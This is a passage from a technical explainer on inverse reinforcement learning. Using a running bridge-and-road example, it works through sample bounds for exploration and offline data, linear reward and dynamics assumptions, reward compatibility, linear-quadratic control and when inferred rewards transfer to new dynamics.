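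If the agent knew its reward in advance, the S in the bracket would disappear and it would need about 120,000 episodes. Preparing for every reward takes about four times as many episodes in this example. With many more states, that factor grows in proportion to S.

### Using the same exploration for IRL

To use this data for inverse reinforcement learning, Lazzati and colleagues replace the strict test for feasibility with a graded one. They measure how much value the expert would lose under a candidate reward compared with the best policy. At the fork, a reward of 0.91 at A, 1 at B and 0 in the trap gives the expert a loss of 0.01. With a reward of 1 at A and 0 elsewhere, the loss is 1. The feasible set excludes both rewards, although the expert's choice is nearly optimal under the first.

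The learner uses the demonstrations to estimate the expert's value under the candidate reward, and the exploration data to estimate the best achievable value. To estimate the loss to within ε for all candidates, it needs the same 520,000 exploration episodes as before, plus on the order of H³·S·A·log(1/δ)/ε² demonstrations, or about 120,000. For a deterministic expert, Lazzati and colleagues point out that an existing result could reduce the number of demonstrations to S·H^1.5·log(1/δ)/ε², or about 950. The number of demonstrations now depends on ε because the learner is estimating the expert's average return, which takes more data than finding out which actions the expert uses.

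If the learner only has to test a short list of plausible rewards, the S in the bracket disappears and the number of exploration episodes falls to about 120,000, the same as for an agent that knows its reward. Larger problems need further assumptions, such as rewards and dynamics that are linear in known features.

### Choosing where to explore

Learning about every part of the environment can be wasteful if the learner only wants to explain one expert. In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) developed AceIRL, an algorithm that chooses where to explore based on how uncertain the reward still is. It has no simulator, so it has to reach a distant state to learn about it. At each state it reaches, it can also observe what the expert would do.

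A simple version of the algorithm treats its uncertainty about the reward as a reward and plans a policy that collects as much of it as possible. The full version also predicts how much the next batch of episodes will reduce the uncertainty, so it doesn't use the whole batch on one poorly known spot. It ignores policies that are clearly worse than the best one under its current reward estimate. The algorithm explores with the resulting policy for a fixed number of episodes, updates its estimates and plans again.

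In simulations, Lindner and colleagues counted the samples each method needed to bring regret below 40 per cent of the gap between the best and the worst policy. One environment, Four Paths, has four chains of states with different random transition probabilities and a goal at the end of one chain. AceIRL needed about 10,800 samples there, random exploration 17,800 and the simple version 24,200. Uniform sampling with a simulator needed only 1,900, so having to travel to each state meant that AceIRL needed almost six times as many samples. The ratio was similar in another environment with long chains. In small grid worlds and random environments, AceIRL was at most marginally better than random exploration. Its advantage also depends on frequent replanning. When the learner updated its plan every 200 episodes instead of every 50, AceIRL needed about 16,200 samples in Four Paths and the simple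 version 52,000.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the worst-case bound for AceIRL is of order H⁵·S·A/ε² samples. This has one factor of S instead of two, but it uses a weaker error measure. For each reward in the true feasible set, the estimated set must contain one whose optimal policies lose at most ε from the starting state, and vice versa. Zhao and colleagues found pairs of problems that are identical by this measure although their feasible rewards differ substantially. When they extended the analysis to hold for all rewards at once, the bound gained a second factor of S. Lindner and colleagues also proved a bound that depends on how much better the expert's action is than the alternatives. It can be much smaller when that gap is large, as at the fork.

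Zhao and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee for their own online algorithm. The algorithm first uses reward-free exploration to find a policy that covers the environment, then collects data with that policy and infers the rewards. In the worst case it needs about H⁴·S²·A/ε² episodes. However, the proof applies only if ε is at most 1/(H⁹·(S·A)⁶), which is about 2·10⁻¹⁹ in the worked example. The theorem describes how the number of episodes grows as ε approaches zero, so we can't use it to estimate the number needed at any realistic accuracy.

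### Learning from a fixed dataset

Often the learner can't explore and has only a dataset that someone else collected. It then can't control coverage, which is how much of the data falls on the states and actions that a given policy would visit. Zhao and colleagues measure coverage with a number, C*. For each state, action and step, they divide the probability that the policy gets there by the probability that the data collector does. C* is an upper bound on the sum of these ratios divided by S·H.

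If we count the fork as the only state, the policy of always crossing has C* = 2 when half of the recorded trips cross the bridge, and C* = 100 when one in a hundred does. If none do, C* is infinite. The amount of data needed grows in proportion to C*, and its leading term is

H⁴·S·C*·log N/ε².

N is the number of functions needed to approximate, with sufficient precision, every V relevant to the learner. If every possible V is relevant, log N is about as large as S.

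The algorithm is pessimistic about poorly covered actions. It computes rewards from the formula with V and L, using its estimated transition probabilities, then subtracts a larger penalty for actions with less data. With high probability, the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error, so the learned reward is no higher than the true one for the same V and L. This satisfies half of the condition for safe planning from the first section. The other half, close agreement on a near-optimal policy, depends on coverage.

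At the fork, suppose the penalty is 1/√n for a route with n recorded trips and the learner's estimates are otherwise correct. With 100 trips across the bridge and 4 along the road, the learner values the bridge at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the road at 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so it crosses the bridge. With 4 trips across the bridge and 100 along the road, it values the bridge at 0.4 and the road at 0.5, so it takes the road and has a regret of 0.3. Pessimism keeps the learner from choosing a route just because poor data make it look good, but the data still have to cover the best route well.

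The planning guarantee also assumes that the learner can find a near-optimal policy for its learned reward in the real environment. If it plans in an estimated model instead, the model's errors add to the regret.

### When the data never show the alternatives

Coverage of the expert's own policy is enough for this guarantee, but not for finding the feasible reward set. Lazzati and colleagues prove that with partial coverage, the learner cannot determine that set even from infinitely many offline samples. They propose instead learning an inner set of rewards that are feasible under every transition model consistent with the data, and an outer set of rewards that are feasible under at least one such model.

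Suppose all the data come from an expert who always crosses the bridge, and that as far as the learner knows, the road could lead to A, to B or to the trap. For a reward to belong to the inner set, the bridge has to be at least as good as the road wherever the road leads:

0.9·r(B) + 0.1·r(trap) ≥ the largest of r(A), r(B) and r(trap).

The inner set contains only rewards that make the trap exactly as good as B, because an average of two numbers can equal the larger one only if the numbers are the same. The expert's true reward is not among them. The outer set contains every reward, because the road might lead to the worse of B and the trap. Once the learner has a record showing that the road leads to A, both sets equal the feasible set.

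For longer tasks, Lazzati and colleagues proved that when the only data come from a deterministic expert, every reward in the inner set gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative. The learner can therefore never be sure that the expert is giving up immediate reward for a later benefit, although recognizing such trade-offs is often the reason to infer a reward instead of copying actions. If the learner also knows that an alternative action leads somewhere different from the expert's, and knows where, the inner set includes rewards that make the alternative better in the short run.

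With limited data, the learner also has to allow for errors in the transitions it has seen. The pessimistic algorithm of Lazzati and colleagues shrinks the inner set and enlarges the outer set until, with high probability, the true feasible set lies between them. Any reward in the inner set then makes the expert exactly optimal. This adds a term to the amount of data required, which grows as H⁶ and becomes large if the dataset rarely includes some of the expert's actions. The learner can also use the two sets to classify a proposed reward as feasible, infeasible or undecided. Lazzati and colleagues tried this on highway driving data with rewards that people can interpret.

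### Is IRL harder than ordinary reinforcement learning?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL from offline data is "no harder than standard RL", since the amount of data differs only by the factor log N. That is a fair summary of the environment samples needed when only a few candidate rewards matter. Recovering the whole feasible set takes up to S times as much data, as in reward-free exploration. The learner also needs demonstrations, or answers from the expert about what to do in a state.

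The amount of data needed depends on how error is defined. Zhao and colleagues compare two rewards with the same V and L, one computed from the true dynamics and the true list of expert actions, and the other from the learner's estimates. The error is the difference between the values these rewards give a policy, averaged over the states the policy visits, and it must be at most ε for every V and L in question. The offline result applies to one policy with good coverage, and the online result applies to all policies. In both results, the error does not measure distance from the expert's own reward, so a learner with zero error would still know only the feasible set.

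## Which assumptions make large problems learnable?

The sample counts in the previous section grow with the number of states, S. Suppose a self-driving car records its position along the road, its speed and its distance to ten other vehicles. If each of these twelve measurements has ten levels, there are a trillion states. A learner can handle that many only if it can use data from one state to learn about others, which requires an assumption about the reward, the dynamics or both.

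### Linear rewards

A linear reward is a weighted sum of d known features:

r(s,a) = w₁·φ₁(s,a) + … + w_d·φ_d(s,a).

If the reward is linear in d features, the learner has to find only d weights instead of a separate number for every state and action. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) repeats Ng and Russell's argument that this form keeps the computation feasible and that the features can capture any nonlinearity. Linearity also means that each answer to a preference question confines the weights to one side of a plane, so a learner can narrow the region of possible weights one question at a time.

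The value of a policy is then a weighted sum too, with the same weights applied to the policy's expected feature totals. A learner that has measured the expert's average feature totals can compute the expert's value under every linear reward at once. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, show how many demonstrations this saves. For a given set of demonstrations, the error in the expert's estimated value is largest at one of the corners of the box of possible rewards. An arbitrary reward consists of S·A·H numbers, so the box has 2 to the power S·A·H corners, and the number of demonstrations grows with the logarithm of that count. With separate weights for each step, a linear reward has only d·H numbers. The requirement falls from the order of H³·S·A·log(1/δ)/ε² to

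H³·d·log(1/δ)/ε².

In the previous section's worked example, with S = 10, A = 4, H = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, describing the reward with three features reduces the number of demonstrations needed from about 120,000 to 9,000. The learner still needs 520,000 exploration episodes, because a simple reward does not make the dynamics any simpler.

The features have to be right. Suppose the learner at the fork uses a single feature that equals 0.6 at A, 1 at B and 0 in the trap. The expert crosses, so 0.9·w ≥ 0.6·w and the weight w cannot be negative. Apart from the zero reward, only positive multiples of the true reward remain, so the learner can infer from one observed choice that the trap is bad. Now suppose the feature instead records whether the agent left the road, so it equals 1 at B, 1 in the trap and 0 at A. The expert's choice again implies only that w is not negative, but every remaining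 reward makes the trap as good as B. The expert's behaviour fits both features, so it gives the learner no reason to prefer the first.

### Linear dynamics

In a linear mixture MDP, the true dynamics are a weighted mixture of d known transition models. Suppose the learner knows that the bridge holds with probability 0.95 in calm weather and 0.75 in a storm. The overall probability of 0.9 corresponds to calm weather 75 per cent of the time. The learner only has to estimate how often storms occur, and crossings of any other bridge in the same region would help it do so.

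*Near-Optimal Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs with Plug-in Solver* (Chen, Hu et al., 2021) presents an algorithm that learns such a model without seeing any rewards. In each episode, it explores where its uncertainty about the mixture could cause the largest error in the value of the next state, for any reward supplied later. It needs on the order of d²·H⁴/ε² episodes, whatever the number of states. A refined version reduces this to d²·H³/ε² if d is larger than H and ε is small enough, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. The agent can then discard its data and give the model to any planner. But finding the largest possible error is a hard optimisation problem in general, and the practical approximation the paper discusses multiplies the number of episodes by d.

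Linear MDPs put structure on the dynamics and the reward together. The reward is linear in d known features, and the same features determine the transition probabilities:

P(s′|s,a) = φ₁(s,a)·μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s,a)·μ_d(s′).

The learner knows the features φ but not the functions μ. Suppose the bridge has features (1, 0), the road has (0, 1), and a ferry has (0.5, 0.5). The ferry must then lead to A half the time, to B with probability 0.45 and to the trap with probability 0.05. Its expected reward is 0.75, halfway between those of the bridge and the road, and the learner can work this out without taking the ferry. The same holds over longer tasks, because the value of taking an action and then following any fixed policy is also linear in the features.

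Reward-free exploration of a linear MDP takes on the order of

H⁵·d·(d + log(1/δ))/ε²

episodes. With d = 3 this comes to 1.8 million in the worked example, more than the 520,000 needed without any structure, because the horizon enters as H⁵ instead of H³. Ignoring constants, the linear bound becomes the smaller one at about 20 states, and it stays at 1.8 million for a trillion.

These savings require the assumption that any two actions with the same features have the same reward and lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. If one of two similar-looking bridges has rotten planks, a feature has to reflect this. We can always satisfy the assumption by using one feature for every state-action pair, but then d equals S·A and the savings disappear. Lazzati and colleagues themselves call the assumption overly strong for many real applications.

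### One unusual choice can collapse the feasible set

The linear MDP assumption makes large problems tractable for an agent that knows its reward. Lazzati and colleagues proved that it does not make learning the feasible reward set tractable. Their counterexample has only one step, so it does not depend on the dynamics.

An example has a million towns, each with a fork between a bridge and a road. The only feature is 1 for the bridge and 0 for the road, so the bridge has reward w and the road has reward 0 in every town, where w is a single weight between −1 and 1. If the expert takes the bridge in every town, any w from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the expert takes the road in one town, the other 999,999 towns still require w ≥ 0, but that one requires w ≤ 0. The feasible set then shrinks from the interval [0, 1] to w = 0, which is the zero reward.

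A learner that has seen the expert cross in 999,999 towns still does not know which of the two sets is correct. It therefore needs at least S observations of the expert, even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can ask about any state. With separate rewards for each state, the odd choice would have affected only the rewards in its own town, but here all the towns share one weight. The result also holds for linear mixture MDPs.

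In longer tasks, too, the zero reward can be the only feasible one. This happens if, at every step, no plane separates the features of the expert's actions from those of the alternatives. Assuming that similar states have similar features doesn't help, because the expert may still act differently in them. If the learner knows the expert's whole policy in advance, the amount of exploration given by the bound for linear MDPs is enough to learn the feasible set.

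Lazzati and colleagues extended the lower bound to experts who are not quite optimal but whose loss lies within known limits. This result is less worrying than it looks, because it can depend on differences too small to matter in any practical application. Suppose the learner in the million towns knows only that the expert loses at most 0.1 on average. If the expert always crosses, the feasible weights run from −0.1 to 1. If the expert takes the road once, the lower limit moves by about 0.0000001. The two sets still differ, which is all the proof requires. The collapse comes from assuming that the expert is exactly optimal.

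### A graded score

Reward compatibility drops that requirement. It uses the graded test from the previous section, which scores a candidate reward by the value that the expert would lose under it:

C(r) = (value of the best policy under r) − (value of the expert's policy under r).

The feasible set consists of the rewards with a score of zero. In the million towns, a weight of 1 has a score of zero if the expert always crosses. If the expert takes the road in one town, and each trip starts in a random town, the score is one millionth. The learner can estimate this score from a sample of towns, because overlooking one exception barely changes the average.

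The algorithm, CATY-IRL, estimates each candidate's score from demonstrations and reward-free exploration, as in the previous section, and accepts the reward if the estimate is below a threshold. If every estimate is within ε of the true score, setting the threshold at Δ + ε keeps every reward with a true score of up to Δ and rejects every reward with a true score above Δ + 2ε. Lowering the threshold would let through fewer bad rewards but reject more good ones.

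In linear MDPs, the numbers of demonstrations and exploration episodes the learner needs, given above, do not depend on S. In other settings, according to Lazzati and colleagues, the algorithm needs a method of reward-free exploration and a reliable estimate of the expert's return. Chen and colleagues provide such an exploration method for linear mixture MDPs. The table shows the resulting orders of magnitude for the worked example with three features and for the same problem with 1,000 states.

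| Structure | Demonstrations, S = 10 | Exploration episodes, S = 10 | Demonstrations, S = 1,000 | Exploration episodes, S = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120,000 | 520,000 | 12 million | 4 billion |
| Linear reward | 9,000 | 520,000 | 9,000 | 4 billion |
| Linear mixture dynamics | 120,000 | 90,000 | 12 million | 90,000 |
| Linear MDP | 9,000 | 1.8 million | 9,000 | 1.8 million |

Structure in the reward saves demonstrations, and structure in the dynamics saves exploration. A learner in a large problem needs both.

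The same bounds hold for experts known to be suboptimal, where the score measures how far the expert's loss falls outside the known limits. For offline data, Lazzati and colleagues compute the best and worst scores a reward could have under any dynamics consistent with the dataset. Accepting rewards with a small positive worst-case score also eases a problem from the previous section, where every certainly feasible reward had to favour the expert's action immediately. This offline method works only in small finite problems because it depends on which individual states and actions the data cover. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* proposes an offline algorithm for larger problems and tests it on a gridworld and on fine-tuning a language model.

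A planner can do badly with a learned reward that has a good score. The previous section's example reward, with A at 0.91, has a score of only 0.01, but a planner that uses it takes the road and has a true regret of 0.3. A good score guarantees only that the expert's policy is nearly optimal under the learned reward, and other policies that are nearly optimal under it may be bad under the true reward. Even a reward that makes the trap as good as B has a perfect score.

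### Faster rates with a noisy expert

The same difference can also serve as an objective, so that the learner searches for the reward with the lowest score instead of testing candidates one by one. With an optimal expert this fails, because the zero reward always scores zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the version for maximum causal entropy experts, who receive a bonus for unpredictability. The learner looks for the reward r that achieves

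min over r of [max over policies of (value under r + entropy bonus) − expert's average return under r].

The inner maximum measures how well an agent could do under r, and the outer minimum selects the reward under which the recorded behaviour compares best with that agent. With the bonus, a zero reward is no longer automatically optimal.

At the fork, let w be the bridge's lead over the road and f the fraction of demonstrations in which the expert crosses. With β = 1, the objective is

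log(1 + exp(w)) − f·w,

apart from a constant. Its minimum lies at w = log(f/(1−f)), which for f = 0.574 is the familiar 0.3.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that the reward is linear and that the objective curves upwards in every direction of the weights. At the fork, the curvature at the minimum is f·(1−f), or about 0.245. If the expert crossed 99.9 per cent of the time, the curvature would be only 0.001, and the learner could hardly distinguish a lead of 7 from a lead of 8. The curvature is zero in any direction that leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged, such as S′-redistribution between B and the trap if each had its own weight. Assuming upward curvature in every direction therefore rules out the ambiguity described in the second section. When that assumption fails, the analysis still applies to the part of the reward that behaviour determines.

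By the main theorem, the squared error in the weights falls as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Errors count for more in directions with more curvature. The unsquared error falls as 1/√n, as it does for an ordinary average. At the fork, 1,000 demonstrations give a standard error of about 0.064 in the lead, and 4,000 would halve it.

The new bound gives a stronger guarantee than earlier work on how closely the learned policy imitates the expert, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the expert's policy and the learned policy give to the expert's trajectories. When the model is right, the objective's excess over its minimum is proportional to this divergence. Earlier bounds on the excess fell as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, while the new bound falls as 1/n. With 1,000 demonstrations,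 the excess at the fork is about 0.0005, whereas 1/√1000 is about 0.03.

The rate is faster because the objective is shaped like a bowl near its minimum. Random variation in the demonstrations moves the estimated weights by about 1/√n, which raises the objective by only about the square of that, or 1/n. The proof shows that the curvature can't change abruptly nearby, and it requires a minimum number of demonstrations that grows as the curvature gets smaller. It doesn't require the demonstrations to cover every state. The proof still applies when none of the rewards fits the expert, but then it guarantees only that the learned policy gets as close to the expert as the best policy in the model can, up to a constant factor.

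Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a matching lower bound for deterministic dynamics and a correct model. Even if the learner knows the weights up to an arbitrarily small neighbourhood, that neighbourhood contains an expert for which, once n is large enough, the squared error is at least of order d/n times the weight of the entropy bonus, with probability at least one half.

When the dynamics are random, using the data efficiently conflicts with being able to compute the answer. Suppose that 1,000 demonstrated crossings include 120 falls into the trap instead of the expected 100. The min-max objective compares this unlucky record with the average returns of other policies, so the extra falls look like a preference for the trap. Maximum likelihood, which chooses the reward that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable, ignores this luck because it depends only on how the expert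 chose in each state. It probably needs fewer demonstrations, but its objective, unlike the min-max objective, is not convex, so a search can get stuck at a reward that is only locally best. Nobody knows whether any algorithm can have both advantages, even in small finite problems.

With deterministic dynamics, the two objectives lead to the same answer.

All of these results assume that the learner knows the dynamics, because it has to compute the best achievable value for every candidate reward. The number n counts only demonstrations and excludes any exploration. Suppose the learner at the fork already knows that A is worth 0.6 and the trap 0. If p is 0.9, a lead of 0.3 implies that B is worth 1, but a learner that believes p is 0.89 would infer 1.011. Observing more of the expert's choices would not remove this error.

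Behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to the expert's actions, needs no model of the dynamics and can also achieve a rate of 1/n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, whose results are entirely theoretical, conclude that inferring a reward is better when the reward is simple but the resulting policy is hard to describe.

### Linear systems with quadratic costs

Control engineers asked the same question decades earlier under a stronger pair of assumptions, linear dynamics and quadratic cost. In a linear system, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control, plus noise. This differs from a linear MDP, where the transition probabilities are linear in the features. The linear quadratic regulator combines a linear system with a cost that is quadratic in the state and the control. *LQR*, a set of course notes, describes it as perhaps the simplest decision problem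 with continuous states and actions.

Suppose x is a car's distance from the centre of its lane and u is a steering correction. The car moves according to x′ = a·x + b·u, and the driver minimises the sum of q·x² + c·u² over all future steps. The best policy is u = −k·x, where k is a constant gain that the driver can compute from a, b, q and c.

In *When is a linear control system optimal?* (1964), Rudolf Kalman posed the inverse problem of finding all the costs for which a given control law is optimal. This set of costs is equivalent to the feasible reward set. For continuous-time systems with a single control, he found that a stable law is optimal for some quadratic cost exactly when its feedback does not amplify disturbances at any frequency.

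We can solve the lane example directly. Eliminating the value function from the optimality conditions gives

q/c = k·(1 − a·m)/(b·m), where m = a − b·k

is the fraction of the deviation left after each step. With a = b = 1, this simplifies to k²/(1−k). A driver who corrects half of the deviation at every step has k = 0.5, so q/c is 0.5. A driver with k = 1.5 overshoots each time and ends up half as far away on the other side. The car still settles in the centre, but the formula gives a ratio of −4.5, so no cost that penalises both deviation and steering explains this driver. Unlike an arbitrary policy in a finite MDP, a linear control law can contradict the assumed form of the cost.

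Unlike linear MDPs, this structure constrains the expert's policy as well as the environment. One noiseless observation away from the centre is enough to determine k, and therefore the driver's action in every state. With n state variables, n linearly independent observations are enough. But the inferred cost can be sensitive to errors in the dynamics model. If the learner's model uses 1.1 for a when the true value is 1, the ratio inferred from the same driver falls from 0.5 to 0.28.

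The example has a unique answer, up to scale, only because its cost contains no product of x and u. If we allow such a term, potential shaping again produces different costs with the same optimal policy. For example, 0.5·x² + u² and 0.5·x² + 2·x·u + 2·u² both lead to k = 0.5, because they differ by x′² − x², which adds the same total for every policy that brings the car back to the centre. In larger systems, the cost is ambiguous even without product terms. With ten state variables and two controls, the control law has 20 numbers, while the two cost matrices have 58 free entries. If the control law and dynamics are known, the optimality conditions are linear in the cost matrices and the value function, so the learner can search the feasible costs efficiently, as Ng and Russell later did for finite MDPs.

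The bridge does not fit this framework. A linear system that the agent can fully control has no traps, because a large enough correction can bring it back from any state, and a quadratic cost cannot represent a sudden drop in value. Within these limits, strong guarantees exist for agents that do not have to infer the cost. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2026) studies a one-dimensional system with unknown dynamics and a safety constraint. It obtains regret of order √T over T steps, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

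LQPR (Linear-Quadratic-Program-Regulator) is a proposal to build safe model-based reinforcement learning on similar foundations. Its proponent claims that it allows proofs of high-probability bounds and suggests that it could help align large language models with human preferences. The proposal covers only small, simplified problems and leaves out generalisation. It describes experiments in simple gridworlds and predicts their outcomes but reports no results. One critic objected that its answer to the alignment problem amounts to training on examples of what people would do and then keeping a human in the loop indefinitely. Another commenter replied that permanent human oversight might not be bad.

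## When does an inferred reward work under new dynamics?

All the guarantees so far assume that the learner plans in the environment where the expert acted. But people often infer a reward, instead of copying the expert's actions, so they can use it somewhere else, such as in another car or on different roads. Suppose the environment's dynamics change and the learner knows the new ones exactly. Any remaining mistake must then come from the reward.

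The table shows how the bridge's lead over the road changes with p for each of the four rewards from the second section that fit a noisy expert's behaviour at p = 0.9.

| Reward function | Lead at p = 0.9 | Lead at p = 0.5 | Lead at p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward (A = 0.6, B = 1, trap = 0) | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| B = trap = 0.9, A = 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B = 0.889, trap = 1, A = 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.4 |
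| Potential shaping (B = 0.9, trap = −0.1, A = 0.5) | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

A learner with the reward in the second row still crosses the bridge at p = 0.5, where the bridge is worth 0.5 and the road 0.6, so it loses 0.1 compared with taking the road. At p = 0 it walks into the trap every time and loses 0.6. Potential shaping does no harm here, whatever the probabilities, but S'-redistribution preserves only the average reward over next states, weighted by the old probabilities.

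### How far the reward can go wrong

Skalse and colleagues proved that S'-redistribution can leave the reward unconstrained wherever the dynamics differ. For any choice of target numbers, one for each state and action where the transition probabilities have changed, some reward fits the old behaviour equally well and has those numbers as its expected rewards under the new dynamics. For each such state and action, the proof solves two linear equations, which keep the average reward under the old probabilities the same and make the average under the new ones equal the target. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

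Even a tiny change in the dynamics can alter the bridge's value. With a reward of 9.9 at B and −80.1 in the trap, the bridge is worth 0.9 when p is 0.9, but 0 when p falls to 0.89.

This example depends on a very large penalty. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, an action's expected reward can change by at most the total variation distance between the old and new probabilities. The bridge is then worth between 0.89 and 0.901 under every fitting reward when p = 0.89. Crossing is the best choice under all of these rewards at every p above 0.6, and it is also the correct choice. Limiting the size of rewards therefore protects the learner against small changes in the dynamics, but not large ones.

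Skalse and Abate give an example in which moderate rewards are enough to reverse the learner's behaviour. An expert walks on a slippery grid that wraps around at the edges. A move right lands on the square directly to the right or on either diagonal square on that side, with equal probability, and the other moves work the same way. One reward that fits their description gives 1 for landing on any of the three squares to the right, −1 for any of the three to the left, and 0 for straight up or down. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for either diagonal on the right, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery grid, both give an average of 1 for moving right, −1 for moving left and 0 for moving up or down. If the grid is no longer slippery, an agent maximising the first reward still moves right, but one maximising the second moves left.

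Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem through potential shaping. Skalse and Abate consider an agent that can go to its destination directly or through an intermediate stop. Suppose we add 9 to the reward for reaching the stop and subtract 10 from the reward for the next step. For an expert with a discount factor of 0.9, the changes cancel, because 9 − 0.9·10 = 0. For a learner with a discount factor of 0.8, they add 1 to the value of the detour. Multiplying both changes by 100 would add 100. Skalse and Abate proved that no behavioural model that allows potential shaping can guarantee an optimal policy under a different discount factor, unless the agent's actions never affect the next state.

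### Restrictions on the reward

S'-redistribution is impossible if the reward depends only on the state and action, which rules out the extreme result above. But transfer can still fail. For example, if the reward for taking the bridge is 0.9, it stays at 0.9 even when the bridge is about to collapse.

If we instead treat A, B and the trap as states with their own rewards, potential shaping makes the reward ambiguous again. A potential of 0.1 at B and −0.9 in the trap lowers B's reward to 0.9 and raises the trap's to 0.9. Shaping also adds the average potential of the next state to the reward for crossing. At p = 0.9 this average is 0.9·0.1 − 0.1·0.9 = 0, so the crossing reward needs no change. At p = 0.5 the average is −0.4, so the learner would have to subtract 0.4 from the crossing reward for the potentials to cancel. It does not, so it overrates the bridge by 0.4.

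Considering only rewards that are nonzero on a single transition works against changes in the discount, since no two such rewards differ by potential shaping. Skalse and Abate point out that restrictions like this help only if the true reward satisfies them and the learning algorithm always returns a reward that does.

Experts with a deadline can reveal more about their reward. Cao and colleagues consider a maximum causal entropy expert with a fixed number of steps, a reward function that does not change over time and a known final payoff. As the deadline approaches, the future matters less, so changes in the expert's behaviour help the learner separate immediate rewards from later ones. The reward is then identifiable up to a constant if the agent can reach every state at the same late step and different action sequences produce enough independent patterns of time spent in each state. In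 a deterministic environment where the agent can also wait at the start, it is enough to have one more step than the agent needs to reach the farthest state. The fork does not meet these conditions because it has only two such patterns for four states.

### Watching the expert in a second environment

The learner can resolve the ambiguity at the fork by watching the same expert when p = 0.5. The expert now prefers the road by 0.1, so with β = 1 it crosses about 47.5 per cent of the time. The two observations give

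0.9·r(B) + 0.1·r(trap) − r(A) = 0.3

0.5·r(B) + 0.5·r(trap) − r(A) = −0.1.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.4·(r(B) − r(trap)) = 0.4, so the reward for B is 1 higher than the reward for the trap. The first equation then gives r(A) − r(trap) = 0.6. Only a constant added to all three rewards remains unknown, and it does not affect any choice. The learner can therefore calculate the bridge's lead as p − 0.6 for any p, including values at which it has never seen the expert.

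An optimal expert reveals less. If it crosses at p = 0.9 and takes the road at p = 0.5, the learner can infer that B is at least as good as the trap, but equal rewards everywhere would also fit this behavior. If the learner also knows that B is strictly better than the trap, it can infer that the expert switches at some p between 0.5 and 0.9. More environments would narrow this range. Cao and colleagues cite work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showing that, without the noise, suitably chosen environments can identify a state-only reward up to an added constant and its scale.

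### When two experts are enough

In longer tasks, each expert's behaviour depends on a value function that the learner does not know. Cao and colleagues derived a general condition for maximum causal entropy experts whose reward depends on the state and action. As in the second section, the reward of the first expert, with policy π₁ and value function V, is

r(s,a) = (1/β)·log π₁(a|s) + V(s) − g₁·E₁[V(s′)].

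A second expert with the same reward satisfies the same equation with its own policy π₂, discount g₂, transition probabilities and value function W. Setting the two expressions equal eliminates the reward:

V(s) − g₁·E₁[V(s′)] − W(s) + g₂·E₂[W(s′)] = (1/β)·log(π₂(a|s)/π₁(a|s)).

If two experts share a reward, equating the rewards implied by their policies gives S·A equations for 2·S unknown values, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. These equations can't determine all the values, because adding a constant to the reward shifts both value functions without changing either policy. Cao and colleagues proved that if this constant is the only remaining freedom, the two experts either determine the reward up to a constant or cannot share a reward. In linear systems with quadratic costs, observing experts with two different discount factors is always enough to determine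 the reward up to a constant.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned this condition into one that a computer can check. The learner puts the coefficients on the left-hand side into a matrix and computes its rank, which is the number of independent equations. Two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2·S − 1. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. The condition also held in a grid with 100 squares, both when the experts faced different amounts of random movement and when they faced the same amount but had different discounts.

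No number of experts is enough to determine the reward fully if their actions can't affect part of the state, such as the weather. An extra reward for calm weather doesn't change what any expert does, because no action makes calm weather more likely. This ambiguity is harmless if the agent can't affect the weather in the new environment either.

Rolland and colleagues therefore asked the less demanding question of when every reward that fits the observed experts leads to an optimal policy in one particular new environment. They proved that this happens exactly when watching an expert in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further. In a grid where wind pushes the agent, the reward was never identifiable. But experts from four environments with different wind patterns were enough for the learner to plan optimally under any other wind pattern, and adding more experts did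 not help.

The second example from Rolland and colleagues is a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for reasons outside its control. Observing two experts gave 552 independent equations, but identifying the reward would have taken 799. The learner could still plan optimally when the standard deviation of the productivity shocks was 0.6, although it had only seen experts facing 0.02 and 0.04. When the reward was assumed to be a weighted sum of output, capital and investment, the two experts were enough to determine the three weights exactly.

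Errors in dynamics estimated from data can make dependent equations look independent. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the second-smallest singular value of the matrix to exceed ε·√(2A) times the larger discount, where ε bounds the error in each estimated transition matrix and A is the number of actions. This singular value measures how strongly the equations constrain the least certain direction apart from the constant. For four actions, a discount of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.025.

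### Environments that differ too little

Even when the dynamics are known exactly and the rank test passes, a finite number of demonstrations can leave the reward poorly estimated. Suppose the second bridge has p = 0.89 instead of 0.5. The two equations are still independent, but to find the difference between B and the trap, the learner must now divide by 0.01 instead of 0.4. The true difference is 1, but with 1,000 demonstrations of a β = 1 expert at each bridge, the standard error of its estimate rises from about 0.23 to about 9.

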